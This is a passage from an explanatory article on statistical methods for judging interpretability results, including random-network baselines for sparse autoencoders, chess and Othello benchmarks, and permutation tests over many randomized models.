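| Latents scored per network | Standard error of the difference | Gap in standard errors | Share reproduced by the baseline |
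|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.024 | 1.25 | 92.5% |
| 200 | 0.012 | 2.5 | 92.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.004 | 7.9 | 92.5% |

With 200 latents, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.006 to 0.054, so the baseline reproduces between 87% and 98% of the score above chance. The data support the claim that training adds to the score, but not that it accounts for most of it.

A small change in the averages can also reverse a conclusion based only on statistical significance. If the baseline's average were 0.88 instead of 0.87, the gap would be 1.7 standard errors and no longer significant, but the share reproduced would rise only from 92.5% to 95%.

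The share also depends on the chance level, which is safer to measure than to assume. If explanations of the wrong latents scored 0.60, perhaps because the scorer could use some difference between the two kinds of passage, the baseline would reproduce 0.27/0.30 = 90% of the score above chance.

Korznikov and colleagues report some gaps that are statistically significant but small. In tests based on three training runs each, they found that full training was significantly better than the partly frozen baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 for causal editing. In layer 19 of Gemma, one of the significant differences in causal editing is between 0.512 and 0.492. An edit that does nothing would score about 0.5, so this difference is little evidence that the trained autoencoder is useful for editing.

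### Latents that an average can hide

Equal averages do not mean that two networks have the same kinds of latents. Here is an invented example with 200 latents from each network:

| Score | Latents in the trained network | Latents in the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 90 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 90 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 10 |

The trained network and the baseline both average 0.755, so comparing averages would show no difference. But the trained network has 40 latents that score 0.9, four times as many as the baseline. It also has 20 that score 0.6, where the baseline has none, and these lower its average.

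To measure the excess, the researcher finds the baseline's 95th percentile, the score that only 5% of its latents exceed, which here is 0.8. If the trained network were no different, about 10 of its 200 latents would also exceed 0.8. Instead, 40 do, an excess of about 30 latents, or 15% of the sample. The standard error is about 3 percentage points, partly because only ten baseline latents lie above the cut-off. Scoring more baseline latents would make the cut-off more reliable.

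The count does not identify which 30 latents score highly because of training, since some of the baseline's latents score equally well. It also fails when more than 5% of the baseline's latents have a perfect score, because no latent can then exceed the cut-off.

A second measure, such as token entropy, can help with both problems. A researcher could count the latents that are high on both entropy and score. Heap and colleagues found such latents only in the trained model. But finding none in the baseline is convincing only if the sample is large. If none of 48 random-network latents passes, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%.

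### Chess and Othello models

Automated explanation scores are a weak test partly because nobody knows which features a language model should have. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by studying two small transformers that predict moves in board games. One was trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million randomly generated games of Othello, in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. The models receive only lists of moves, but the chess model predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, and earlier work had found that simple classifiers could recover the board from both models' activations.

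Karvonen and colleagues trained over 500 autoencoders for each game. They checked the latents against facts such as "there is a knight on f3", with one fact for every combination of square and piece. Chess has 8 × 8 × 12 = 768 such facts and Othello has 128. The researchers used two measures:

- **Coverage** asks whether the dictionary has a good detector for each fact. A latent counts as "on" when it exceeds a set fraction of its maximum activation. The researchers find the latent that best detects each fact, and average these best results over all the facts.
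- **Board reconstruction** asks whether the latents together reveal the board. Using 1,000 games, the researchers find the latents that are right about a fact at least 95% of the time when they are on. On another 1,000 games, they predict that a piece is present whenever any of its reliable latents is on, and compare the predicted board with the real one.

Both measures use the F1 score, which combines precision (how often the fact is true when the latent is on) with recall (how often the latent is on when the fact is true):

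F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A latent that detects a knight on f3 only in one common arrangement of pieces might have a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.3. Its F1 score would be 0.46, which lowers coverage, but several such latents for different arrangements could together reconstruct the board very well.

The baseline was an autoencoder trained on a version of the transformer with random weights. For comparison, the researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that learn from the correct answers. The table gives the best result for each technique.

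| Measure | Random model | Trained model | Linear probe on trained model | Random score as share of trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 23% |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 1% |
| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 52% |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 8% |

The reconstruction scores separate the trained and random models almost completely. Coverage separates them less well, probably because it takes the best of thousands of latents for each fact, which gives a random model many chances to get a partial match. The chance level of F1 also depends on how often a fact is true. If a fact is true in 10% of positions, a latent that is always on has a precision of 0.1, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.18. The Othello coverage of 0.52 should therefore be reported with the random model's score, which is half as high.

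Heap and colleagues object that board games are very different from language. They expect language to be sparse in a way that matches meaning, since a concept such as "serendipitous" appears rarely, but a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare. A random transformer that only preserves the structure of its input could therefore have latents that look meaningful for text but not for chess.

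The objection is reasonable, but the experiments differ in their measures as well as their data. Karvonen and colleagues compared latents with the state of the board, which the model has to work out from the whole list of moves. They note that many of their latents reflect surface properties such as the presence of certain tokens. Those latents would do well on an automated explanation score, and random chess models might too. Scoring the chess latents with the method used for language would show how much the data matter.

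The approach is hard to apply to language, where no list of correct features exists. Even in chess, the researchers chose which facts to test, so a latent for a strategic idea missing from their list would not count. But the results suggest that a measure for language should test for something that the individual tokens do not reveal.

### Testing against many random networks

A single random network shows what one set of random weights can do. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes comparing the trained network with many random ones and treating each interpretability finding as a statistical hypothesis. The test has four steps:

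1. Choose a number that measures how good the explanation is, such as the average score of the latents or the accuracy of a probe.
2. Compute this number for the trained network.
3. Randomize the network B times and apply the whole method to each random version.
4. Count the random versions that do at least as well as the trained network, and compute the p-value:

p = (1 + count) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, p is 1/21 = 0.048 if none scores at least as high as the trained network, and 4/21 = 0.19 if three do. The formula adds 1 to both counts because the trained network counts as one more draw. If training made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to have any rank among the 21, so it would come first by chance one time in 21.

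The paper applies the test to linear probes, not to SAE latents. In the first experiment, probes used BERT's activations to predict whether film reviews were positive or negative. Probes on every layer of the trained model did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly reinitialized copies. Random layers probably preserve enough information about individual words, such as "awful", for a probe to use. The trained model's advantage tended to grow in later layers, so the result doesn't prove that training adds nothing.

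In the second experiment, probes identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. Only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the token embeddings.

In the third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations on their names. The baseline kept the model's trained embeddings but randomized its transformer layers. In the final layers, the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the randomized versions, while the embeddings scored about 100 above guessing. These numbers are large partly because random networks differ little from one another, and the paper describes the actual improvement as slight.

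The paper also answers the objection that interpretability needs better methods rather than more statistics. It argues that many recent improvements, including random baselines, are themselves statistical remedies that researchers introduced one case at a time. Another objection is that explanations need only be useful in practice, but a test of usefulness can also give a false positive if it has no baseline. The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses.

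Passing the test does not show that an explanation is the only correct one. Suppose a network copies its input to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. An explanation that uses only A predicts every output correctly, and so does one that uses only B. Both could easily beat a random-network baseline. To find out that the network uses both units, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by setting A to 1 when the input is 0.

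The paper argues that such tests can require little computation, and this is true for some baselines, such as rotating a layer's activations or shuffling the labels for a probe. Testing SAE latents against random networks requires more, because every random network needs its own autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor to train each autoencoder, so 20 random networks would take about 240 hours at that rate.

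### What published comparisons report

Random baselines do not yet seem to be routine for sparse autoencoders, judging by recommendations from 2025 and 2026. Heap and colleagues call for making them routine, and Korznikov and colleagues offer theirs as a reusable protocol. Korznikov and colleagues also write that earlier researchers treated good results on the standard measures as evidence that autoencoders learn a model's true features. They cite SAEBench, a public benchmark from which they took several of their own measures.

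Studies that do include baselines vary in how much they repeat:

| Study | Baseline | Sample | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and colleagues | Random board-game models | Best result for each technique | Single figures without error ranges |
| Heap and colleagues | Randomized Pythia models | 100 latents per autoencoder | Five seeds, for the smallest model only |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Partly frozen autoencoders | 200 latents per autoencoder for interpretability | Three seeds for the other main measures, one run for interpretability |
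| *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* | Random BERT and Pythia models | 500 to 1,000 sentences for BERT | 100 random networks per experiment |

Readers can check the arithmetic of a comparison only if the paper reports more than two averages. The most useful additions are the number of latents, the spread of their scores, the chance level, the share of dead latents, and the variation between training runs. Publishing every sampled latent's score would also let others compare the full distributions.

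### Common errors

A baseline can be too weak for the claim being tested. In the experiment with place names, probes on Pythia's embeddings explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. After the embeddings passed through random layers, probes explained only about 38%. A trained final layer that merely preserved the embeddings' information would therefore score about 7 percentage points higher than the random layers. To show that the trained layers add information about geography, a researcher needs probes on those layers to explain more than 45%.

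Using one random seed can make a result look more certain than it is. The calculation with 200 latents covers the luck of which latents the researcher happened to score, but not the luck of training. Suppose that retraining an autoencoder with a new seed typically shifts its average score by 0.02. The standard error of the difference then becomes

√(0.012² + 0.02² + 0.02²) = 0.031

The gap of 0.03 is now about one standard error. Scoring thousands more latents from the same two autoencoders would not help, because nearly all remaining uncertainty comes from the seeds.

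If a language model's latents got higher interpretability scores than a random network's, that would support the claim that training made them easier to explain. It would not show that the model uses them, since a network can contain information that plays no part in its predictions. To test whether the model uses the latents, the researcher has to change them and compare the effect on the model's output with the effect of equally large changes along random directions.
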